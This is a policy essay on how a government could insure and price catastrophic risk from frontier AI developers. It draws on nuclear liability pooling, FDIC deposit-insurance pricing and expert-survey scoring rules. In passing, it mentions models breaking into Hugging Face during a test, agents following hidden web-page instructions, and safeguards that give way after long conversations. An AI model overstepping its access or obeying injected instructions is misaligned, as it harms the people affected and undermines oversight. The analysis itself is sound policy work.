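Most of the six could probably find $2.5 billion. In 2025, Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability was extremely unlikely to bankrupt leading developers such as Google and Meta but could quite possibly bankrupt the start-ups. His figures are already out of date. He put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $2 billion, but Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that it had passed $65 billion. On that figure, $2.5 billion would be less than 4 percent of a year's revenue.

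Revenue is a poor guide to what a company could pay after an accident, though. The NRC could use reactor owners' earnings to judge whether they could pay, but a developer that spends more than it takes in has no earnings and would have to draw on its reserves or raise more money from investors. OpenAI's projections once implied a loss of as much as $14 billion in 2026. An AI regulator would need to look at how much cash a developer had and whether its investors were committed to providing more.

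Equal premiums would also be harder to justify. Under the flat nuclear premium, larger companies still pay more because they own more reactors. AI has no obvious equivalent of a reactor. A company could reduce a per-model charge by releasing fewer, larger models, and small developers could not afford to join if the charge were per company. Cohere, a Canadian developer, had annualized revenue of about $100 million in May 2025. As a seventh member with an equal share of a $15 billion pool, it would have owed more than 21 times that revenue.

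Dividing the cost in proportion to members' revenue would make the pool more affordable, but Google's share would be based largely on its advertising revenue. A small developer would also have little at stake. If it had 1 percent of the members' combined revenue, it would contribute only $50 million after causing a $5 billion accident.

### When the other members are rivals

Having few members does strengthen each member's incentive to invest in safety. If a $10 million safety improvement cut the pool's expected losses by $50 million, one of six equal AI developers would save $8.3 million, compared with about $526,000 for the owner of a single reactor. The developer's saving would still be $1.7 million less than the cost of the improvement, so the developer would need some further incentive, but much less than the reactor owner would.

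But these members compete for the same customers. Nuclear operators can send staff to inspect one another's plants without revealing much of commercial value. An AI developer would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers see how it trains its models or which weaknesses it has found. Trout and colleagues argue that a mutual could be independent of any one member, and it could employ its own inspectors. The members would still own it, though, and the largest could press for rules that were expensive for smaller rivals to follow.

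A developer could even benefit from a rival's accident. If OpenAI caused an accident that cost the pool $5 billion, each of the other five would owe about $833 million, but some might win enough of OpenAI's customers to make up for it. But Trout thinks an "AI Three Mile Island" could damage the whole industry's reputation. Which effect was stronger would depend on whether the public blamed one company's carelessness or the technology itself.

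Shared failures would be harder to manage. The nuclear pool depends on the other plants still earning money when one is in trouble. AI developers may share more weaknesses than reactors do, since an attack that works on one model may work on several. Trout and colleagues also point out that a single court ruling can suddenly create new liability for many companies. After a serious accident, investors might stop funding the start-ups just as their premiums came due.

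Suppose two of the six companies each cause an accident that costs the pool $10 billion, and both go bankrupt. Each of the six owes $3.3 billion for the two accidents combined. The other four pay, but the bankrupt two leave $6.7 billion of the $20 billion unpaid. ANI guarantees at most $60 million of unpaid retrospective premiums for multiple incidents, which would cover less than 1 percent of that gap. Either the other four would have to pay more or the government would have to guarantee the rest.

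The law would also have to define what counts as one accident. A reactor accident begins at a known site, but a faulty AI model might give thousands of hospitals, banks and law firms bad results over several months. If the law treated these losses as one incident, a single limit would apply to all of them. If it treated each customer's loss separately, none might be large enough to trigger the pool. CSIS considers this one of the main reasons an AI version would need to be very different from the 1957 Act.

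Finally, a voluntary pool would leave out some developers. A company needs an NRC licence, and the cover that goes with it, to run a large reactor in the United States, but it needs no comparable federal licence to release an AI model. The six signatories do not include Microsoft, Amazon or the French developer Mistral, and the pool would not compensate people harmed by those companies' models. Companies outside the pool would also benefit from its safety research without paying for it.

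Congress could make membership compulsory above some threshold, as the 100 MWe rule does for reactors. One possible threshold comes from a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026, which for other purposes defines large frontier developers as companies that build cutting-edge models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A threshold based on revenue would miss a small company with a dangerous model. It would also be hard to apply to models that anyone can download, because other people can modify and run them long after the developer has left the pool or closed.

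### Would insurance make developers more careful?

Insurance can make a company less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. But an insurer can also make the company more careful by inspecting it, charging it more for taking risks or refusing to cover it. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout concludes that this oversight could outweigh moral hazard for frontier AI if the government designed the system carefully.

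Trout sees little to gain from private cover for ordinary product failures. Customers already avoid a chatbot that makes things up, so developers have a strong commercial reason to fix it. He sees a better case for covering catastrophes that mainly hurt people who aren't the developer's customers. Companies racing for market share gain little from preventing a disaster that may never happen, and safety research is expensive and produces results that rivals can use. He adds that young companies with confident founders are especially likely to underestimate rare dangers.

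His direct evidence is suggestive at best. He cites press reports of developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's decision to disband a team working on how to control future systems, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to get more priority. This evidence shows that many people think developers do too little, but not that an insurer would know what they should do instead.

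Trout does not think the main problem is that developers would be too poor to pay for an accident. He doubts that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of one. That seems right, but it also suggests that a premium of a few million dollars would have no effect. An insurer would have to influence developers mainly by setting conditions and threatening to refuse cover.

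Trout therefore favours a narrow mandate. Developers would have to insure against catastrophes but not routine losses, and they could not simply use a captive insurer. A single specialist insurer, preferably a mutual, would cover the few largest companies. With no competitor to undercut it, the insurer could demand better safety practices without losing customers, and it would benefit from any safety research it paid for. He does not expect such an insurer to appear unless the government intervenes.

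The best evidence against this view comes from cyber insurance, which grew into a profitable business without making its customers much safer. CSIS describes work by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked few hard questions about security, and arguably helped finance criminals by reimbursing ransom payments.

CSIS replies that cyber insurers failed because they could not tell how well their customers were protected and did not pool data on incidents. It recommends having licensed independent organizations check AI systems and creating a shared incident database. The nonprofit Fathom paid for the CSIS research and has an interest in that conclusion, because Fathom developed the idea of these organizations. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that data is needed but want regulators to require it.

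Trout's design answers part of the cyber objection, because a single insurer would not have to compete on price. But ANI has no competitors either, and it has little financial reason to study accidents that would cost far more than its policy limit. A mutual responsible for $15 billion would have a stronger reason to study the worst accidents, but only for losses up to that amount.

If developers could not operate without insurance and only one insurer sold it, that insurer could also decide, in effect, which of them stayed in business. If the insurer were a mutual, the developer's competitors would own the body making that decision. Trout responds that INPO has worked well under similar conditions. His 2024 paper describes how INPO helped get two senior executives removed from a utility that had ignored its warnings, by taking those warnings to the company's board and to the NRC, which could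 have shut the plant. An AI mutual would have no equivalent regulator to turn to.

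## What would a frontier AI regulator have to judge that the NRC does not?

An AI regulator would have to decide what to insure, how much cover to require, how to measure exposure, which events trigger payment and how often to change the terms. The NRC rarely has to make these decisions, because most were set by Congress or ANI or follow from a reactor's physical size. If the government also charged developers for public cover, the regulator would need to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. A fair charge for $10 billion of cover would be $100,000 a year if the annual chance were 1 in 100,000 and $100 million if it were 1 in 100, and nobody can yet say with confidence which estimate is closer.

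### Model, developer or deployment

The NRC attaches its requirements to a reactor, which has a licence, a rated power and a fixed address. An AI regulator could attach them to a model, to the company that develops it, or to each business that uses it.

A model looks most like a reactor, but models are harder to tell apart. Developers update them after release, and customers train them further on their own data, so the regulator would need a rule for when a changed model counts as a new one. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes charging developers for each training run, which would avoid some of this difficulty because a run is a large, expensive event. But under that scheme, a developer would pay no more for a model that millions of people use for three years than for one it withdrew after a week.

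Insuring each deployment separately would track ordinary losses best. Trout and colleagues point out that an AI agent that trades for a brokerage poses very different risks from one that summarises documents for a law firm, even if both run on the same model with the same safeguards. But the regulator would have to assess thousands of businesses, and this approach would miss accidents that happen before deployment, such as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

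The developer is probably the best party to hold cover for catastrophes. It has money, it can change its models, and its cover would include its own tests. Trout also chooses developers, because he thinks they can prevent accidents most cheaply. The regulator could still base a developer's charge on its models and how they are used.

### How much cover, with no market to copy

The NRC requires operators of large reactors to carry as much liability insurance as American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) offers. Insurers offer too little AI coverage for that rule to work, so an AI regulator would have to choose an amount and defend it.

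Trout suggests cover of about $2 billion or more for the few leading developers, limited to specific catastrophes. He does not derive the figure from an estimate of what such a catastrophe would cost. Trout and colleagues put the direct losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001 at $14 billion for lives and $42 billion for property, in 2026 dollars. Cover of $2 billion would have paid less than 4 percent of that total.

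Their figure for the same attacks rises to about $150 billion once it includes lost economic output. The regulator would therefore have to decide which losses to cover before deciding how much cover was enough. Among the estimates Trout collects for a catastrophic cyberattack on the United States, one from 2019 gives $23.8 billion in insured losses, and one from 2023 gives $1.1 trillion in economic losses over five years. He thinks different definitions explain much of the gap.

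Price-Anderson covers only legal liability. If AI law did the same, a shop that lost sales because frightened customers stayed home would probably have no claim, and the required financial protection could be far below the total economic damage. The regulator could then describe several possible accidents, estimate what courts would award in each, and require enough to pay for all but the worst. Both the accidents and the awards would be guesses, but outsiders could see and challenge them.

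### What replaces megawatts and neighbours?

The NRC's formula for smaller reactors uses heat output and nearby population. A frontier AI regulator could use three substitutes, but each fails in a different way.

| Measure | Closest nuclear equivalent | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Heat output | Misses better methods and anything that happens after training |
| Users or usage | Nearby population | Can be lowest for the most dangerous models |
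| Capability thresholds | None in the NRC's insurance rules | Depends on how good the tests are |

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. A regulator can know it in advance, and it tends to rise with what the model can do. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing, so Trout would use "effective compute", which multiplies the number of calculations by a factor for the efficiency of the training methods. A government agency would estimate this factor, whereas a reactor's heat output in megawatts needs no such correction. If a developer uses 10²⁶ calculations and the agency thinks its methods are three times as efficient as the baseline, its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁶. If the agency had chosen ten instead of three, a fee proportional to effective compute would have more than tripled, though the developer had done nothing differently.

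Usage is a sensible measure for routine errors, since a system that answers more questions will usually give more wrong answers. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers count requests to a model, or the volume of text it handles, because company revenue is a crude proxy. For catastrophes, usage can be misleading. When Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, it gave early access to operators of critical infrastructure so they could repair their systems. The model had few users because it was dangerous, so a per-user fee would have produced a low total when the danger was most unusual. Developers also cannot count everyone who uses a model that anyone can download.

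Capability thresholds come closest to measuring the hazard. The regulator could charge more for a model that can find unknown software flaws or help someone make a biological weapon. This would create a jump like the one reactors face at 100 MWe, and a developer just below the line would save the whole difference. A reactor's size is hard to disguise, but a capability test shows only what the testers managed to make a model do, so a weak test will understate the danger. A dangerous ability can also prevent harm. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos to help ship 423 security fixes in April 2026.

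I would expect any workable rule to combine these measures.

The regulator could use compute to decide who must take part, capability tests to set the base charge, and usage to adjust that charge for models whose providers can count their users.

### Defining the accident before it happens

The NRC's radiation test for an extraordinary nuclear occurrence has a practical advantage: anyone with the right instruments can check whether an accident meets it. An AI regulator would have to invent an equivalent. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) compares three possible triggers for catastrophe bonds, under which investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens:

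- **A court award** identifies who is liable, but victims may wait years for it.
- **A measurable event**, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, allows fast payment. But it may happen without causing harm, and a disaster may happen without it.
- **Total losses across the industry** avoid arguments about which company was responsible, but they also weaken each company's reason to be careful.

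The article suggests setting money aside after a technical failure and releasing it once a court finds liability. For public cover, it would make sense to pay some of it immediately, as the insurers did after Three Mile Island.

Proving what caused an accident would be harder than at a reactor, because much of the evidence would be in the developer's own records. Trout and colleagues say an investigator might need the instructions an agent received, the tools it used and the decisions it made. An agent may also have followed hidden instructions on a web page that has since changed. The regulator would therefore have to specify, well before any accident, which records developers must keep.

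The regulator would also have to define what counts as a single accident. After the 2001 attacks, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI insurance policies specify how losses are grouped, such as whether similar errors from one bad dataset count as one loss. Suppose public cover of $10 billion starts once an event costs more than $500 million, and one dataset causes 1,000 losses of $12 million each. The public cover pays in full if the losses count as one event, because they total $12 billion, but pays nothing if they count as 1,000 events, because none reaches $500 million.

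### How often to change the terms

Nuclear terms can stay the same for decades, as the $30 indemnity fee has. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. If that pace continues, it will grow eightfold in a year, so even a one-year-old assessment could describe a much weaker system than the one in use.

They recommend repeating technical tests frequently, perhaps every quarter, and auditing all of a company's controls once a year. Government rules change more slowly. On 25 June 2026, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, approved a proposal to change its charges. It took comments until 31 August, so the comment period alone lasted most of a quarter (Orrick, *FDIC proposes assessment and resolution submission changes for insured depository institutions*, 2026).

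An AI regulator could avoid this delay by writing the method into its rules and letting the results change with each new test. Developers would still need some warning of their costs. As a compromise, the regulator could base charges for new models on the latest tests and update charges for existing ones once a year. Cover for harm from models already in use should not lapse just because they did worse on a new test.

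### A fair charge for $10 billion

Suppose the government promises to pay $10 billion if a developer causes a qualifying catastrophe, and that any such catastrophe would use the full amount. Ignoring administration, the fair charge is:

yearly charge = yearly chance of the catastrophe × $10 billion

The table gives the answer for three probabilities and sets them beside some actual and proposed insurance prices, scaled up to $10 billion.

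| Basis for the charge | Share of cover | Yearly charge for $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 percent | $100,000 |
| NRC's indemnity fee for a 250 MWt reactor | 0.0015 percent | $150,000 |
| Chance of 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 percent | $10 million |
| ANI's average for a one-reactor site | 0.22 percent | $22 million |
| Chance of 1 in 100 | 1 percent | $100 million |
| AI Frontiers' estimate of expected loss | 2 percent | $200 million |
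| Quotes that insurers gave Trout | 6 to 10 percent | $600 million to $1 billion |
| AI Frontiers' estimated price of a bond | 10 to 14 percent | $1 billion to $1.4 billion |

The last three rows probably overstate the price of this cover. They come from discussions of policies or bonds worth a few hundred million dollars, and an accident of that size should be more likely than one costing $10 billion. AI Frontiers gives its 2 percent as an estimate, without a model to support it. The increase from 2 percent to at least 10 percent reflects what investors would want for taking a risk they cannot measure. A government could charge less, because it does not have to attract investors.

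Regulators will not soon be able to estimate the probability of a $10 billion loss reliably from experience. Suppose six developers had each operated for five years without one. If each developer's chance of such a loss were 1 in 10 a year, there would still be about a 4 percent chance that none of them had one. Ruling out a chance of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence would take the six developers more than 500 years without such a loss, and their models would have to stay the same throughout.

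Uncertainty also pulls the fair price towards the pessimists. If a regulator were 90 percent sure that the chance was 1 in 100,000 but thought there was a 10 percent possibility that it was 1 in 100, the charge would be:

(0.9 × $100,000) + (0.1 × $100 million) = about $10.1 million

Almost all of the charge comes from the view that AI is dangerous, which the regulator thinks is probably wrong. Two regulators could agree that AI is very likely safe and still set charges that differ by a factor of ten, because one gives it a 10 percent chance of being dangerous and the other 1 percent.

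### Flat fees, size schedules and scores

The simplest method is to charge every developer the same fee, perhaps $10 million a year. A flat fee is cheap to collect and hard to manipulate, but it gives developers no reason to be more careful, since nothing they do can change what they owe.

A size schedule would charge more for larger models, as the NRC does for larger reactors. Trout objects that the nuclear fee could influence an operator only when it chose how powerful a plant to build. In his later article, he partly defends such crude prices. He argues that even if they cannot reward a careful company, they can discourage every company from doing too much of something risky. He suspects that competition makes developers release products too quickly and widely. A charge on size could therefore help if it were large enough for developers to notice.

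A score could reward care more directly. AI Frontiers proposes a "Catastrophic Risk Index" that would draw on work by evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research, and would add a surcharge for developers with weaker safety practices. Trout and colleagues explain how tests could feed into a price. Performance evaluations estimate how often a system fails in expected conditions. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave, shows how bad a failure could be. Their schematic formula, which they designed for insurers of AI agents, is:

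premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × shared-failure allowance) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Multiplying so many estimates also multiplies their errors. If each of the six terms in the numerator were double its correct value, the premium would be 64 times the correct amount.

Property insurers already use scores in this way. One American system rates communities from 0 to 105.5 points for their ability to put out fires, and property owners in places with better ratings pay less for insurance. Insurers can compare these ratings with a long record of fires, but AI has no similar record of catastrophes.

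A score could still be useful if it ranked developers correctly, even if nobody knew the right average charge. Trout and colleagues say that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40 percent after engineering inspections. On a $10 million charge, that variation would be worth up to $4 million to a developer. The regulator could first test the scores by publishing them for a few years without basing charges on them, then checking whether low-scoring developers had more incidents. This evidence would be imperfect because a company that prevents small failures may not be better at preventing a catastrophe.

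### Asking experts, and paying them to be honest

Trout's own method for setting the charge is to survey experts, including people at the companies that will pay it. He assumes that developers know things about their risks that a government inspector would struggle to discover. The scheme would work as follows:

1. A government agency chooses a set of possible disasters and estimates the harm from each.
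2. Every year, it asks experts how likely each disaster is within a given time, for a model trained with a given amount of effective compute.
3. Each expert also predicts how the other experts will answer.
4. The agency pays experts according to a scoring rule that rewards honest answers.
5. It combines the probabilities with its estimates of harm to produce a scale of fees, which stays fixed until the next survey.
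6. A developer pays the fee for each large training run, and it may start one only if it took part in the last survey.

For example, if the survey gave a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster and a 1 in 50,000 chance of a $200 billion one, the expected harm would be $10 million plus $4 million, so the fee would be $14 million.

The scoring rule in the fourth step is the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

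score for an answer = log(actual share who gave it ÷ share that people predicted)

Suppose the question is whether a disaster has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Everyone predicts that 20 percent of experts will say yes, but 30 percent do. Those who said yes score ln(30 ÷ 20), or about 0.41, and those who said no score ln(70 ÷ 80), or about −0.13. Experts also earn points for predicting the others' answers accurately.

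This encourages honesty because people who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more common than other people do. An expert who privately thinks the risk is high should expect the others to underestimate how many people share that view, so answering honestly is the expert's best strategy. The argument works only if the expert believes most of the others will be honest too.

Developers have a reason to lie, since lower estimates mean lower fees. Trout suggests making the survey payments large enough to outweigh the savings from a lower fee, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Most respondents would be independent experts. The agency would fine anyone who colluded, reward whistleblowers, and ban participants from running their own surveys of experts just before the agency's.

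If the regulator ignores a developer's answers when setting that developer's own fee, the developer could have a reason to exaggerate. Trout notes that honest answers could raise its competitors' fees, which he counts in the scheme's favour, but exaggerated answers could raise them even more. A developer might also worry that a plaintiff would use a frank estimate against it in court after an accident.

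A more basic difficulty is that the scoring rule rewards experts for answering honestly, whether or not they are right. If they all overlook the same danger, they can be paid for honest answers that produce a fee that is far too low. Because the agency chooses the questions, it may never ask about the disaster that happens. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

He would spend some of the fees on safety research through quadratic financing, which gives more public money to projects with many contributors. In its basic form, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the public fund. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the fund would add nothing. This would give rivals a reason to pay for research that helps them all,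 as long as one company could not pass itself off as several.

### How the FDIC prices banks

The FDIC, unlike the NRC, charges riskier institutions more for public insurance. The FDIC's *historical information assessments* (2024) lists the rates in force since January 2023. An established small bank pays between 2.5 and 32 basis points (hundredths of a percent) a year, and a large or highly complex one pays between 2.5 and 42. The FDIC applies the rate to roughly a bank's assets minus its equity, so a large bank with a base of $10 billion pays between $2.5 million and $42 million a year.

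For established small banks, the deposit insurance rate depends on a statistical model that uses financial ratios to estimate the chance that a bank will fail within three years. The FDIC's *Assessments* (2016), the rule that introduced this model, also sets minimum and maximum initial rates according to the bank's CAMELS rating. Supervisors give that rating after judging the bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market changes. The formula keeps supervisors from setting rates at will, and the limits tied to their rating keep the rate from being too far off if the formula gets a bank's risk wrong.

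The FDIC could fit its model to the hundreds of American banks that failed after the 2008 financial crisis, and banks publish accounts in a standard form. An AI regulator with six developers and no catastrophes to study could not build a similar model. It could more easily copy the second half of the FDIC's design, by using audit ratings to move each developer within a fixed range.

The FDIC's history also shows how hard it is to keep charging for risk when few institutions are failing. Under its first risk-based system, a law soon prevented it from charging well-capitalised, highly rated banks once the insurance fund reached a certain size. According to the FDIC, more than 95 percent of insured institutions paid nothing for almost ten years. Congress allowed it to charge them all again in 2006, two years before the financial crisis.

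The FDIC proposed in June 2026 to reduce its rates again. The proposal would cut initial rates by two basis points for small banks and one for large ones, and would move 76 banks into the small category (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Large banks could also save up to one basis point by preparing for their own failure. Its deposit insurance fund equals 1.43 percent of insured deposits, above the legal minimum of 1.35 percent but below the FDIC's long-term target of 2 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDIC’s Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees*.

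An AI fund would face stronger pressure of this kind. It might collect money for decades without paying a claim, and developers would have another argument for a lower charge after each claim-free year. As the clean-record calculation shows, a few claim-free years would be very weak evidence about a 1 in 1,000 risk.

### What a regulator can find out in 2026

Any score needs information, and American law in 2026 provides only some of it. According to CSIS, an Illinois law signed in July requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A congressional discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan also includes incident reporting.

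Connecticut has gone furthest on audits among the states CSIS describes. A law that Governor Ned Lamont signed on 2 June allows the state to license up to five independent verification organizations in a pilot from July 2027. The state will set the outcomes it wants, and the organizations will decide how to test for them. Companies can choose whether to take part, and those that pass can use the result as evidence in a civil lawsuit. Virginia has ordered a study of the same idea.

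California's two audit measures were still bills when CSIS described them. Senate Bill 813 would license private bodies to certify AI systems and would protect certified developers from some liability. Assembly Bill 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and accept its oversight.

As CSIS describes them, none of these measures requires a developer to carry insurance. They would also leave a regulator without much of the information it would need to set a price. Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, and voluntary audits tend to attract companies that expect to pass. The regulator would still need regular test results, usage figures and access to developers' records. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could share summary scores from classified tests, such as those for biological weapons or hacking, which private evaluators could not run.

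People could also become less honest in reporting incidents if the regulator used their reports to set charges. CSIS wants a voluntary database like the one for American aviation, which removes names from reports and gives people who file them some protection from penalties. Pilots would have less reason to report a near miss if it raised their airline's insurance bill. An AI regulator should therefore base its charges only on the serious incidents that developers must disclose by law, not on voluntary reports.

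### The case against pricing the risk

Trout reports that Schwarcz and Wolff, the critics of cyber insurance, also doubt that insurers could price the risk of a particular frontier developer. Trout replies that a government agency would struggle too, because most of the expertise is inside the companies. That is a fair defence of insurers, but also a good reason to doubt any price the agency might set.

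Trout concludes from a review of past disasters that insurers do reasonably well at pricing dangers they have thought of and fail badly on the others. Life insurers had included pandemics in their models and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Cyber insurers had not expected a pandemic to affect them, and they faced a surge of claims when criminals exploited the sudden move to remote work. Because frontier AI is so new, a large share of the danger may come from risks insurers have not thought of.

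Developers could also manipulate their scores by training models to pass the known tests, giving evaluators limited access, or looking for a more lenient auditor. Trout and colleagues warn that a model that refuses a harmful request at first may comply after ten exchanges, so a short test could give a high score to a safeguard that fails in longer conversations. Changing the tests often would help, but it would make scores from different years harder to compare.

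Even an accurate price might be too small to influence a developer. If a developer had a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster, the fair price would be $100 million a year, about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's reported yearly revenue. But most people would not want a company to run that risk at any price, especially if the same accident could kill thousands of people or cause far more damage than the coverage would pay for.

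Licensing deals with that problem more directly. A regulator that could suspend a developer's sales for a week could threaten a company of Anthropic's size with a loss of about $1.25 billion. It could also require a particular safeguard, such as better isolation for dangerous tests, without knowing whether the chance of an accident was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The NRC's orders after Fukushima worked this way.

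A licence gives developers little reason to exceed its minimum requirements. A risk-based charge could give them one once the risk scores had a track record. Until then, a regulator would do better to set the charge by size, though this is crude, and use tests and audits to decide what developers must fix before they can operate.
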